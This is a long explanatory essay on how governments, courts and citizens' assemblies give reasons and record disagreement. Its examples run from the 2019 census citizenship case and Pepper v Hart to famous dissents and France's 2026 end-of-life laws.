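Roberts's preference for reasons given at the time rests on the assumption that they are more likely to be genuine, but a year earlier he had dealt with one that was not. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had predicted the question would lower the response rate among noncitizen households by 5.1 percent, and had recommended using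 existing government records instead.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a Supreme Court majority held that Ross had weighed this evidence and made a reasonable choice. He would have won on his published explanation alone, but he lost because of what the judges learned about its origin.

Soon after the lawsuits began, Ross filed an extra memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time and that his staff had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers then argued that the government's file was incomplete, and both sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and the early documents contained no hint of voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but considered it his job to "find the best rationale". The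 director first approached Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question, and the department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

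Roberts concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived", but his test was narrow. Officials may take office with their minds made up, look for legal support afterwards and have political motives that they never mention. Ross went too far because the only reason he gave seemed to have played no real part in his decision. The test would still allow much of what counts as rationalization, because an official could publish a minor reason that he does hold and leave out the one that mattered most.

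Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought the evidence proved at most that Ross had favoured the question from the start, and he feared that opponents of any policy would now allege pretext and demand the agency's files. The majority shared some of that concern. Judges normally look only at the record the agency submits unless challengers make a strong showing of bad faith, and all the justices who addressed the point thought the trial judge had ordered extra evidence too early.

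The challengers were also lucky that Ross's own memo undermined his stated reason. A secretary who had expressed his wishes only in conversation might well have won, which gives future officials a reason to write less down.

The ruling left Ross free to try again with an honest reason, but it came on 27 June, and the government had told the Court that it had to finalize the census form by the end of the month, SCOTUSblog reported that day. The administration dropped the question in July, which probably made the remaining lawsuits moot, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The president instead ordered agencies to share their citizenship records, much as the Census Bureau had recommended.

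### What agencies do after a court sends a decision back

The Commission reached the same result again and Ross ran out of time, but neither case shows what usually happens after a remand. Published opinions are a poor guide because they normally end with the remand, and the agency's next decision may never reach a law library.

Schuck and Elliott (1990) noted in *To the Chevron Station* that administrative lawyers generally assume a court's ruling controls what the agency does next, and they were among the first to test that assumption. They found that agencies made major changes after 40 percent of remands in cases from the 1980s, according to *D.C. Circuit Review*, a Notice & Comment column on the federal appeals court in Washington. The columnist had expected a lower figure. He had just described a case in which the postal regulator lost, readopted the same pricing formula with a revised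 analysis, and won.

Pierce's *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?* reviews ten studies and finds that courts uphold about two-thirds of the agency actions they review. If courts send all of the other third back to the agencies and 40 percent of those lead to major changes, then about 13 of every 100 challenges end in a major change. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of cases. Some of those agencies would have changed course anyway, for instance under a new president.

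In *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, Walker and Saywell (2021) used freedom-of-information requests to get the agency's heavily redacted decisions in immigration cases. They matched 213 of these decisions to the court rulings that had sent the cases back.

| Outcome after remand | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant won at least some of the relief sought | 108 | 50.7% |
| Immigrant lost (nine of them by failing to appear) | 44 | 20.7% |
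| Hard to classify, including 34 cases closed or terminated | 61 | 28.6% |

These people had lost before the agency, so winning half the time after remand is a striking change, but the courts' reasoning may not have been the reason for it. The cases took 2.2 years on average to come back, long enough for a person's circumstances to change. In addition, 92 percent of the immigrants had lawyers, and the courts had selected cases where something had gone wrong. Better evidence of influence is that the immigration appeals board discussed the court's reasoning in nearly 80 percent of its decisions after remand, and at length in nearly a quarter. Walker and Saywell warn against generalizing from their sample.

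*PTAB Remand Not Always Deja Vu*, a post on the patent-law blog Patents Post-Grant, gives a similar figure for another agency. It reports that the US patent appeal board reversed some part of its original ruling in over half of remands across two years. Reversing part of a ruling is a lower bar than making a "major change", so the 40 and 50 percent figures do not show that agencies have become more responsive.

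Agencies also vary widely in how quickly they respond when a court sends a decision back. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to consider costs when it decided to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) reports that the agency reissued the rule within months, using cost data it already had. Most of the utilities that had sued no longer wanted the court to cancel the rule, because they had already invested in the equipment. By contrast, an asylum case that the Supreme Court sent back in 2009 spent more than eleven years with the immigration authorities. Glicksman and Hammond suspect that, without a specific court order, agencies have almost as much freedom after a remand as before it, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

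An agency or legislature that returns with the same decision and better reasons is not always evading the ruling. The environmental agency had to show that its rule was justified after counting the costs, and critics could then challenge its figures. But challengers who end up with the same decision have paid for years of litigation and received only an explanation.

It is also hard to tell from reported cases how much the legal standard matters. Pierce found that the doctrine a court invoked made little difference to who won. *Deference Realities* (2026), which used language models to classify a large set of cases, likewise finds no consistent link between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. Judges' stated standards may not drive their decisions, as a legal realist would conclude. Or agencies may write more careful decisions when the law gets stricter, and challengers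 may bring weaker cases, so the win rate could stay the same even if the standard matters a great deal.

The *Chenery* rule may have most of its effect on decisions that nobody challenges. Courts review less than 2 percent of immigration rulings, for example. Walker and Saywell summarize a study of a dozen agencies' appeal systems in which officials told interviewers that they discuss remands at meetings and use them in training. But these officials had an interest in appearing responsive, and nobody has measured how much the rule improves the original decisions.

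### The duty to give reasons in the European Union

European Union law goes further than the American rule because it covers legislation as well as administrative decisions. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that legal acts "shall state the reasons on which they are based". EU regulations and directives therefore open with a list of numbered reasons, called recitals, and the Court of Justice can annul an act that lacks adequate ones. (Separate laws deal with explanations of automated decisions.)

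In an early case about inadequate reasons, Germany asked the European Commission to let it import 450,000 hectolitres of cheap wine for distilling at a reduced tariff. The Commission allowed 100,000, explaining that, according to the information it had collected, Europe produced plenty of such wine. In 1963 the Court annulled its refusal to allow the rest because the Commission had given no figures that Germany or the judges could check.

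The Court asks for less in general legislation, where it is usually enough to describe the situation that led to the law and its broad aims. It also treats whether an institution has given reasons separately from whether those reasons are right. Like its American counterpart, it does not normally let an institution supply a missing explanation during the lawsuit. A contrived reason like Ross's would raise the separate issue of misuse of powers. Challengers would have to show by objective evidence that the institution's main purpose was not the one it stated.

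### Reading a statute in the light of the debate

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has a general duty to give reasons for a statute. Judges mostly use a legislature's record to decide what unclear words in a statute mean. Frankfurter did this in *Chenery*, quoting a Senate committee report to show that Congress had meant to give the Commission broad powers.

British judges refused to consult Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates, for this purpose until *Pepper v Hart* (1993). Teachers at Malvern College, a private school, could send their sons there for a fifth of the usual fee. A 1976 law taxed employees on the cost of such benefits to the employer. The teachers argued that they owed no tax because the school had empty places, so an extra boy cost it very little. The tax authorities wanted to count a full share of the school's running costs. But while the bill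 was in committee, a Treasury minister had been asked about this situation and had said that the cost would be very small.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided for the teachers. Lord Browne-Wilkinson admitted that he would have ruled for the tax authorities if he had not read the debate. He set three conditions for using Hansard:

- The statute must be ambiguous or obscure, or its literal meaning must lead to an absurdity.
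- The statement must come from a minister or another promoter of the bill.
- The statement itself must be clear.

Lord Mackay, who dissented on this point, objected to the cost, since lawyers would have to search Hansard in almost every case just to be safe. Lord Steyn later raised the deeper objection that a minister speaks for the government, so treating his words as Parliament's intention lets the government make law by explaining it. Steyn preferred to see the case as stopping the government from going back on an assurance it had given Parliament. That reading fits the facts well and makes the case a clear example of a public body being held to its word.

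British courts have limited how far they will hold Parliament to its recorded reasons. In 2003 the House of Lords held that judges assessing whether a statute violates human rights may use Hansard for background, but may not treat the statute as less justified because the arguments recorded there were weak.

American judges had used legislative history far more freely, and Justice Antonin Scalia became the best-known critic of the practice. In *Blanchard v. Bergeron* (1989) his colleagues relied partly on cases cited in a Senate report to interpret a law on lawyers' fees. Scalia suspected that a staff member had put the citations there to influence judges, perhaps at a lobbyist's suggestion. He doubted that many members of Congress had read the report, let alone the cases. He also argued that only the text of a law passes both chambers and goes to the president for signature, so nothing else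 has legal force.

His suspicion had some basis. In 2005 Congress passed a law limiting court challenges by detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Two senators later inserted into the Congressional Record a long exchange that never took place on the Senate floor, in which they agreed that the law covered pending cases. In the text, one even remarks that their time is running out. The senators then cited the exchange in a brief to the Supreme Court. The majority noticed that it had been inserted and gave it little weight. Scalia, dissenting, thought the insertion made no difference, since senators usually speak to an empty chamber.

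Defenders of legislative history, among them Justice Stephen Breyer, reply that staff and lobbyists also draft the text of bills, which members often don't read either. Members rely on committee reports to learn what they are voting on, so a court that ignores the reports may misread what Congress did. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff members, and respondents from both parties called legislative history the most important guide to a statute after its text. Staff may overrate legislative history because they write it, but they also know how members use it.

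This answers Scalia's doubts about committee reports better than his doubts about speeches. Members can read a report before they vote, and opponents can object to any misleading passage. The minister's answer in *Pepper v Hart* could also be challenged before the vote, but the senators' exchange about Guantánamo could not.

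## Dissents that later became law, and how often that happens

A dissent has no legal force because the majority decides the case. But Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said that a dissenter is "writing for a future age" and hopes the Court will come round (quoted in New Jersey State Bar Foundation, 2025). American lawyers usually support this hope with a few famous examples. In those cases the law did move towards the dissenter's position, but later judges and legislators often took less from the dissent than its reputation suggests.

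### Harlan on segregation

In 1890 Louisiana ordered railways to carry Black and white passengers in "equal but separate" carriages. Homer Plessy, who was seven-eighths white, sat in a white carriage to test the law and was jailed in New Orleans. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). Justice Henry Billings Brown wrote for the majority that a state could make reasonable regulations in line with local custom. He added that if Black citizens felt the law marked them as inferior, it was only because they chose to read it that way.

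Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented alone in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). He wrote that everyone knew Louisiana meant to keep Black passengers away from white ones, not the reverse. If a state could separate railway passengers by race, he saw nothing to stop it from making Black and white people walk on opposite sides of the street, or from separating Protestants and Catholics. "Our Constitution is color-blind," he wrote, and he predicted that the ruling would do as much harm as the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which held that Black Americans could not be citizens.

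For about fifty years the dissent had almost no influence. Lawyers for the NAACP, the civil rights organization, then used it in their campaign against segregated schools. But when the Court ruled for them in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned differently from Harlan, finding that segregation harmed Black children psychologically. Tucker's *Plessy v. Ferguson* quotes Warren's statement that "modern authority" supported this finding, whatever psychologists had known in 1896. Harlan had thought the law's purpose was obvious in 1896 without any help from psychology.

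By 1954, the NAACP had spent years winning narrower cases, the Justice Department had told the Court that segregation was damaging the country abroad, and Warren had just replaced a more hesitant chief justice. The Court might well have reached the same result if Harlan had never dissented. Harlan might not have gone as far as the Court did. In 1899 he wrote the unanimous opinion that let a Georgia county close its Black high school while it still supported one for white girls.

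When the Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion quoted Harlan's "color-blind" passage against the universities, while Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson invoked Harlan in her dissent supporting them. Harlan's text gives some support to both sides. The passage also condemns any "ruling class" or caste, and it opens with his expectation that white Americans would stay dominant in wealth and power. Because a dissent does not bind the court, later readers can choose the parts that support their position.

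Other dissents by Harlan also became law, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2022) notes. In 1883 he argued that Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to ban racial discrimination in transport and public accommodations, and the Court later upheld the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on that ground. He also dissented in 1895 when the Court ruled against the federal income tax, and a constitutional amendment later reversed that ruling.

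### Brandeis on wiretapping

In the 1920s, federal agents without a warrant spent months wiretapping the telephone calls of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), five of the nine justices held that this was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, because the agents had not entered his property or taken anything physical. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the amendment protects privacy, which he called "the right to be let alone", so it made no difference where the agents had connected their equipment. He warned that the government might one day be able to reproduce private papers in court without removing them from the drawer.

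Congress restricted wiretapping by statute in 1934, but the constitutional rule requiring a physical intrusion lasted until *Katz v. United States* (1967). In that case, FBI agents had recorded a gambler with a device attached to the outside of a telephone booth. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", and the Court agreed with Brandeis that no physical intrusion was necessary. Stewart did not adopt Brandeis's broader principle, however. He denied that the amendment creates a general right to privacy and left the right to be let alone largely to state law.

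The old rule had also become hard to defend. In 1942 the Court had allowed agents to hold a listening device against an office wall, but in 1961 it ruled against police whose microphone touched a heating duct inside a wall. Lawyers could see without Brandeis's dissent that a constitutional right should not depend on whether a microphone was against a wall or a few inches inside it.

Later opinions also show that citations are a poor measure of a dissent's influence. According to The New Republic, Justice Antonin Scalia once reasoned exactly as Brandeis had in *Olmstead*, but would not cite him because Scalia rejected the idea of a right to privacy. Roberts did cite the dissent in 2018, when the Court required police to get a warrant for records of a mobile phone's past locations.

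### Ginsburg on equal pay

Lilly Ledbetter was a manager at a Goodyear tyre factory in Alabama. By the end of 1997 she earned $3,727 a month, while the lowest-paid man in the same job earned $4,286. Federal law gave her 180 days to complain of discrimination. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the 180 days ran from each decision about her pay, so she was years too late to challenge the decisions that had set it.

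Ginsburg explained in her dissent that this rule would defeat many honest claims, because pay gaps grow in small steps and employees often don't know what their colleagues earn. She would have treated every unequal paycheck as a new violation. She noted that Congress had overturned several of the Court's employment rulings in 1991, and wrote that it was again up to Congress to act.

The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of January 2009 adopted the paycheck rule. Its preamble also followed Ginsburg's practical argument, stating that the Court had ignored the reality of wage discrimination. Of the three dissents, hers most closely matches what the later decision-maker did. But many lower courts and the federal employment agency had been using the rule before she wrote. A bill to restore it failed in the Senate in April 2008, when supporters fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. It passed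 once an election had changed the Senate and the presidency.

Legislators sometimes respond to less famous dissents too. The law firm Duane Morris describes one that a state law revision commission noticed. The commission recommended a clarification, and the legislature enacted it the following year.

### The denominator

Nobody has a sound count of how many dissents later became law. Researchers have counted how often later judges cite dissents, which is easier but doesn't show whether the dissents became law.

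A court rarely has the opportunity to adopt a dissent outright. By the end of the term that began in 2024, the Supreme Court had overturned earlier decisions in only 236 of its 29,202 rulings, according to the Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average. *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court* (Smelcer, 2015) found 148 cases in which the Court overruled a decision that had drawn a dissent. Together, the two counts suggest that roughly two-thirds of overrulings had a dissent available to adopt, though Pew's count covers about a decade more.

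Smelcer then paired each dissent with the majority opinion that later overruled the decision, and studied the 180 pairs in which both decisions came after 1945. Justices should be most likely to rely on an old dissent in these cases. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight* (2018), two other political scientists, Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson, began with a much wider sample of 5,795 dissents written between 1937 and 2014.

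| What researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents, 1937–2014 | 5,795 | |
| Cited at least once by a later majority, not negatively | 923 | 16% |
| Dissents paired with the opinion that overruled the decision, after 1945 | 180 | |
| Cited in the overruling opinion | 74 | 41% |
| Cited positively | 46 | 26% |
| Reasoning adopted | at least 15 | 8% |
| Reasoning adopted explicitly | at least 9 | 5% |

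Citing a dissent is very different from adopting it. When the Court barred the execution of juvenile offenders in 2005, Justice Anthony Kennedy cited an earlier dissent by Justice William Brennan only for a point about how little control young people have over their surroundings. By contrast, when the Court struck down laws against gay sex two years earlier, Kennedy wrote that Justice John Paul Stevens's dissent from a 1986 ruling "should have been controlling" then and should control now.

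Fifteen adoptions among several thousand dissents is well under one percent. That is a minimum, because it leaves out dissents that judges followed without saying so and dissents that influenced an area of law without an overruling. It also leaves out all three dissents described above, because *Plessy* and *Olmstead* are too old for Smelcer's sample and Congress, not the Court, reversed *Ledbetter*.

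A dissent can also help lawyers attack a different precedent from the one its author opposed. In 1988 Scalia dissented alone when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law creating prosecutors whom the president could not freely dismiss. Root (2026), in *Trump, Scalia, and the Unitary Executive*, notes that Justice Clarence Thomas repeatedly cited this dissent in a later case on presidential power, and that the Trump administration cited it when defending the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The administration won in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Court overruled what was left of a 1935 decision protecting such commissioners. The 1935 decision was unanimous, as Newser notes, so the Court had no dissent from it to adopt, and a count like Smelcer's would miss anything Scalia's dissent contributed.

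### Why some dissents succeed

Hinkle and Nelson found that later majority opinions cite a dissent more when it uses more negative emotional words and more unusual words, probably because readers remember it. One of their examples is Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's 1983 dissent in an abortion case, which proposed asking whether a restriction places an "undue burden" on women. The dissent contained 55 negative emotional words and 126 unusual ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. The Court applied her test in 1992, but O'Connor was still on the Court and helped write that opinion, which surely mattered more than her choice of words. The Court abandoned the test in 2022.

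Smelcer's results suggest that both politics and legal craft affect whether an overruling majority cites an earlier dissent. Majorities were less likely to cite a dissent by justices whose voting records differed from their own, and more likely to cite one built on many precedents. Either result could arise because the dissent persuaded someone, or because the new majority already agreed with it and wanted support. A third of the dissents in her sample had not been cited by any justice before the overruling.

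In 1987 and 1989 the Court restricted what juries deciding on a death sentence could hear about the victim and the victim's family. It reversed itself in 1991, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist borrowed from a dissent to explain why. Justice Thurgood Marshall protested that neither the law nor the facts had changed: "Only the personnel of this Court did." On his account, the new majority used the dissent to justify something it already wanted to do, which comes close to rationalization. The dissent still gave readers an argument to examine and lower courts a rule to follow.

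Some evidence suggests that dissents can also influence the law slowly. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, found that criticism by lower courts and lawyers was among the best predictors that the Roberts Court would depart from a precedent. A good dissent gives those critics arguments years before the justices reconsider the precedent, though the study does not show how much of the criticism came from dissents.

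### A moral disagreement on the record

In 1982 the British government asked a sixteen-member committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research under licence up to the fourteenth day after fertilization, as ministers told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). The majority thought the embryo deserved some protection but not enough to rule out useful research, according to *When are we human?* in The Biomedical Scientist.

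The report ended with three signed expressions of dissent. Three members opposed all embryo research, arguing that it is wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then destroy it. Another four accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. The committee therefore split nine to seven on whether embryos could be created for research. The last dissent came from two members who wanted to allow surrogacy in limited cases through licensed agencies, whereas the majority wanted to ban surrogacy agencies.

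Members of Parliament took up the same disagreement. In a November 1984 debate recorded in Hansard, one speaker accused those who would allow research only on spare embryos of not facing reality, because better techniques were leaving fewer of them. In a free vote in 1990, Parliament chose to permit embryo research rather than ban it, including research on embryos created for the purpose. Cave finds that the law the committee recommended was still in force, with amendments, in 2022. Parliament came closer to the dissenters' view on surrogacy in 1985, when it banned commercial agencies but left non-profit ones lawful.

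The committee divided most closely over creating embryos for research, which turned out to involve very few embryos. According to an opinion piece in the New Statesman (2000), British clinics created 763,509 embryos between 1991 and 1998 and gave 48,444 of them to research, while researchers created only 118. The small number would not reassure someone who believed that embryos must never be created for research, and no later event could settle whether she was right. Harlan's dissent, by contrast, contained predictions that readers could check. The Warnock dissents were useful mainly because they showed Parliament that people who had heard the same evidence still disagreed, and on what grounds.

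### Courts that publish dissents and one that does not

A judge on the European Court of Human Rights who disagrees with a judgment may attach a signed opinion. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court have been able to do so since 1970. According to a passage that Smelcer quotes, a German dissent leaves the judgment's authority intact but contributes to a debate among lawyers that may lead the court to revise its position. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment without votes or dissents, and its judges swear to keep their deliberations secret.

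Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *The Judicial Trilemma*, interviewed current and former judges at international courts to explain such differences. They argue that the states designing a court can have at most two of three things in full:

- Independence means that judges can decide without improper outside pressure.
- Accountability, in their narrow sense, means formal checks on judges, above all the need to seek reappointment.
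- Transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

The conflict arises because a government that can see a judge's votes and decide whether she keeps her job can punish her for them. "Accountability" here has a much narrower meaning than usual, since publishing votes and reasons is normally considered a way of answering to the public in itself.

| Court | Judges' terms | Individual views | What the trilemma predicts |
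|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Signed | Independent |
| German Constitutional Court | Twelve years, not renewable | Signed | Independent |
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Secret | Independent |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Signed | Open to pressure |

The histories of the German court and the human rights court fit the theory well, since in both cases lawmakers acted as if public votes and reappointment were dangerous together. The German law that introduced dissents in 1970 also ended the reappointment of judges. The human rights court for years combined signed opinions with renewable six-year terms. In 2010 European governments replaced the renewable terms with a single nine-year term, saying they wanted to strengthen the judges' independence.

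Secrecy protects judges less reliably. At the World Trade Organization, three members of the appeals body heard each case and kept any dissent anonymous. The United States still blocked one member's reappointment in 2016, citing rulings he had joined. Formal rules don't settle how judges behave either. The *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes a contributor's examples from Latin America, where courts in Colombia and Venezuela came under pressure despite rules meant to protect them, while courts in Costa Rica and Argentina gained some independence despite strong formal checks. The trilemma therefore describes what governments could do to judges better than what they actually do.

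*Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (Hillman 2017), by a former member of the trade body, would put independence first. Among the designs that protect it, a single long term with signed opinions gives outsiders much more information than a renewable term with secret votes. Readers of an EU judgment cannot tell whether the judges were unanimous or split eight to seven. They can often read a signed opinion by an advocate general, a court officer who recommends a result, but the advocate general writes before the judges do and so cannot point out flaws in their reasoning.

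### What dissents cost

Dissents can weaken the authority of a ruling. Rehnquist cited the narrow votes and "spirited dissents" in the two earlier death-penalty cases as one reason to overrule those cases. Early American justices seem to have feared this, since Smelcer finds that they dissented less when the Court was unpopular or under attack. That pattern largely disappeared after the 1930s, when the Court was more secure. A new or embattled court may have good reason to present a united front, but an established one has much less reason to.

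Dissents may also make the law less clear. The New Republic notes that lower-court judges often use a dissent to avoid following the majority. Epstein, Landes and Posner found that dissents lengthen majority opinions, which adds to colleagues' work. But a majority that has to answer a dissent may spell out what it did and did not decide.

Signed opinions let both admirers and governments single out individual judges. SCOTUSblog reports that the law professor Suzanna Sherry has proposed abolishing both dissents and signed opinions to make Supreme Court justices less like celebrities. But anonymity would also stop readers from comparing a judge's opinions for signs of favouritism.

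Judges who disagree with a decision often don't dissent, even where they are free to. Epstein, Landes and Posner found fewer dissents in federal appeals courts with heavier caseloads, and in smaller courts, where judges work with the same few colleagues for years. A unanimous opinion may therefore mean that the judges agreed, or that one of them disagreed but decided a dissent was not worth the effort.

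## How citizens' assembly reports record disagreement and what followed

An assembly with nearly two hundred members cannot print every dissent in full, as a court with nine judges can, and still produce a readable report, so its organizers need another way to record who disagreed and why. The French Citizens' Convention on the End of Life, which met from December 2022 to April 2023, put more effort into this than most. Parliament has since legislated on the subject, so outsiders can compare the report with the law.

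### A report in which "we" disagree

The prime minister asked the convention whether France's rules on end-of-life care suited every situation or ought to change. Under the 2016 Claeys-Leonetti law, doctors could sedate some dying patients until death but could not help anyone to die. The convention's 184 members, aged 20 to 87, spent 27 days on the question and heard about sixty experts and public figures. CESE, the advisory council that ran the convention, reports in its *Rapport de la Convention Citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) that nobody dropped out.

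In the main vote, 76 percent of members favoured opening access to assisted dying, 23 percent opposed it and 1 percent abstained. Assisted dying here covers both assisted suicide, in which the patient takes a lethal drug, and euthanasia, in which someone else gives it.

La Grande Conversation's *Deux conventions citoyennes* (2023) recounts that the organizers expected a split and considered allowing a separate minority report, as France's national ethics committee had done in the past, or annexing dissents to the main text. Members quickly rejected both ideas, saying that they all belonged to the convention on equal terms and that the final text should reflect the whole range of their views.

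They therefore wrote the arguments for both sides as "we". They first gave seven reasons for assisted dying, including suffering that palliative care cannot relieve, the limits of sedation, and the unfairness of a system in which some patients travel abroad to die and others cannot. They then gave five reasons against it. Opponents thought France should apply the existing law properly before changing it, and they feared for vulnerable patients and an already weakened health service. In the first list "we" call assisted dying a pledge of fraternity, while in the second "we" call the freedom to choose one's death contrary to fraternity. No judge would sign an opinion that argued both sides this way, but readers can see from it that part of the disagreement was about what people owe one another, which more evidence on palliative care would not settle.

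The convention also divided into eight opinion groups, from those who wanted only the existing law to those who wanted assisted dying without medical conditions. Crédoc, the research centre that evaluated the convention, found that the organizers introduced these groups after some members in the minority complained that nobody was listening to them. In its survey, 57 percent of members said the groups encouraged discussion.

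Each group wrote its own statement, and the opponents used theirs partly to explain what had changed some members' minds. They mentioned doctors and nurses who did not want to end a patient's life, foreign examples that had failed to convince them, and supporters who had sounded like campaigners. Schauer noted that judges seldom describe how they reached a decision. The opponents at least tried to explain what caused their view as well as what justified it, though their account may be incomplete or too flattering. Crédoc also found that 22 percent of members settled on an opinion only at the end, while the convention was drafting its report. The writing may have helped them decide, as with some of Wald's judges.

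The length of a group's statement is a poor guide to its support. The opponents, with 23 percent of the vote, had about three pages, as did the group that wanted euthanasia alone, an option that 3 percent of members preferred. Another group's statement was a single sentence.

### What the vote annex adds

Only the annex of votes shows how much support each view had. Members could choose one preferred form of assisted dying: 40 percent wanted patients to have a free choice between assisted suicide and euthanasia, 28 percent wanted assisted suicide as the rule and euthanasia as an exception, and 10 percent wanted assisted suicide alone. Members also rated nineteen detailed models, and the ratings give a different impression.

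| Model | Who would qualify | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted suicide, euthanasia as an exception | Adults meeting two of three medical criteria; minors in exceptional cases | 3.33 |
| Assisted suicide only | Adults with an incurable illness, untreatable physical suffering and at most months to live | 3.26 |
| Free choice between the two | Adults with at most months to live, or with untreatable and incurable pain | 3.14 |
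| Assisted suicide, euthanasia as an exception | As in the first row, but adults only | 3.07 |
| Both forms, no medical conditions | Anyone with a lasting and lucid wish to die | 2.52 |
| Assisted suicide only, no medical conditions | Anyone who has received the required information | 2.00 |

Few members preferred assisted suicide alone, but a strict version of it outscored free choice, probably because many members who wanted something broader could accept it. The gaps are small and the models differ in several ways, so a difference of a tenth of a point means little.

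According to 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026), the 2026 law normally requires patients to take the drug themselves and lets a doctor or nurse give it only if the patient is physically unable to. Parliament thus chose the form preferred by 28 percent of the convention, not the one preferred by 40 percent. Models of this kind did receive the highest ratings, which a defender of the law could cite, but those top-rated versions would have admitted some minors, and the law covers adults only. The two comparable adults-only versions scored 3.07 and 3.14, no better than free choice for adults. Both the defence and this reply depend on the annex.

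The annex also shows how the voting threshold affected which proposals became recommendations. The convention voted on 105 proposals for improving care under any law, and the 65 that won roughly two-thirds support went into the main text. Proposals on the procedure for assisted dying needed only half the votes. About 55 percent agreed that doctors should have tried every treatment before a patient could ask for assisted suicide, so this became a recommendation, though it would have failed under the two-thirds threshold. The annex also lists proposals that members rejected, such as a constitutional right to decide the end of one's life, which lost by 43 percent to 40.

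The annex does not show how individuals voted. While 23 percent opposed opening access at all, only 18 percent ticked "opposed" when asked which form they preferred. Some opponents probably used the second question to name the form they disliked least, but readers cannot check this from the published percentages.

### From the report to the law

When members delivered the report in April 2023, 92 percent had approved it. The president of the National Assembly, Yaël Braun-Pivet, promised that every member of parliament would read each line, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne donne son feu vert à l'ouverture du chantier*. Members of the convention later explained their work to parliamentary committees. One of them, Jean-Noël Jourdan, told a National Assembly committee that the 184 people could not agree on a single position but were all convinced that assisted dying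 must never replace palliative care. At another Assembly hearing, a speaker stressed that the minority had also wanted the report adopted because they felt they had contributed to it.

Parliament eventually passed two laws. According to Lombard's *Lois sur la fin de vie* (2026), the law on palliative care, dated 26 May 2026, passed almost unanimously in both chambers. The law on assisted dying faced much more opposition. *French lawmakers legalize euthanasia and assisted suicide* (2026), from the Catholic news site Aleteia, gives the final vote on 15 July as 291 to 241, with 29 abstentions. The majority had shrunk since February, when the vote was 299 to 226, with 37 abstentions.

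Parliament's record of that earlier vote, the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du mercredi 25 février 2026* (2026), lists every deputy by name and party, so anyone can look up which 17 of the National Rally's 122 deputies voted yes. The convention printed its members' names, many with only an initial for the surname, but did not link them to votes. That difference is easy to defend because deputies, unlike convention members, have to face voters.

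The opponents' first argument was that France should deal with the problem "in the right order", starting with palliative care. The palliative-care law did come first, by almost three months, but the minority can hardly take credit for it. Almost everyone in the convention (97 percent) wanted better end-of-life care, and Lombard traces the law to advice the national ethics committee gave in 2022, before the convention met.

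The opponents might also doubt that the new law achieves what they asked for. Lombard notes that a 1999 law already promised access to palliative care. In 2023 the national auditors calculated that, at the current rate, training every established family doctor in it would take over a century. That year, members of the convention counted 21 of France's roughly one hundred departments without a specialist palliative care unit. A speaker quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 22 juin 2026* (2026) said that two years of the government's strategy had added 600 palliative beds and twelve specialist units.

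Some of the opponents' other worries correspond to safeguards in the assisted-dying law. Opponents had warned that the practice would distress medical staff and drive some out of the profession. The law lets staff refuse to take part, and its preference for self-administration limits how often they must be involved. A doctor who receives a request must tell the patient about palliative care and ensure access to it if the patient wants it, but cannot impose it. Lombard thinks this answers the fear that people will ask to die because they cannot get care, though it does so only where the care exists.

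The losing side's concerns appear in the final law as limits on the practice, and the report had presented them partly as warnings to heed if parliament went ahead. This does not show that the minority's text produced these safeguards. More than three-quarters of the convention supported letting staff refuse, so the majority had already taken up that worry. Doctors and religious leaders had put many of the same arguments to the convention, and could put them to deputies directly. In June 2026 the speaker mentioned the convention as one contribution among nearly ten reports, several consultations and many hearings.

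LCP's *Aide à mourir* reported that the prime minister asked the Constitutional Council to review the law on three points, starting with human dignity. On 14 August the Council upheld the whole text, with three reservations about staff's right to refuse, according to 24matins. The president signed the law four days later, but patients cannot use it until the government issues the necessary decrees, which it hopes to do by early 2027.

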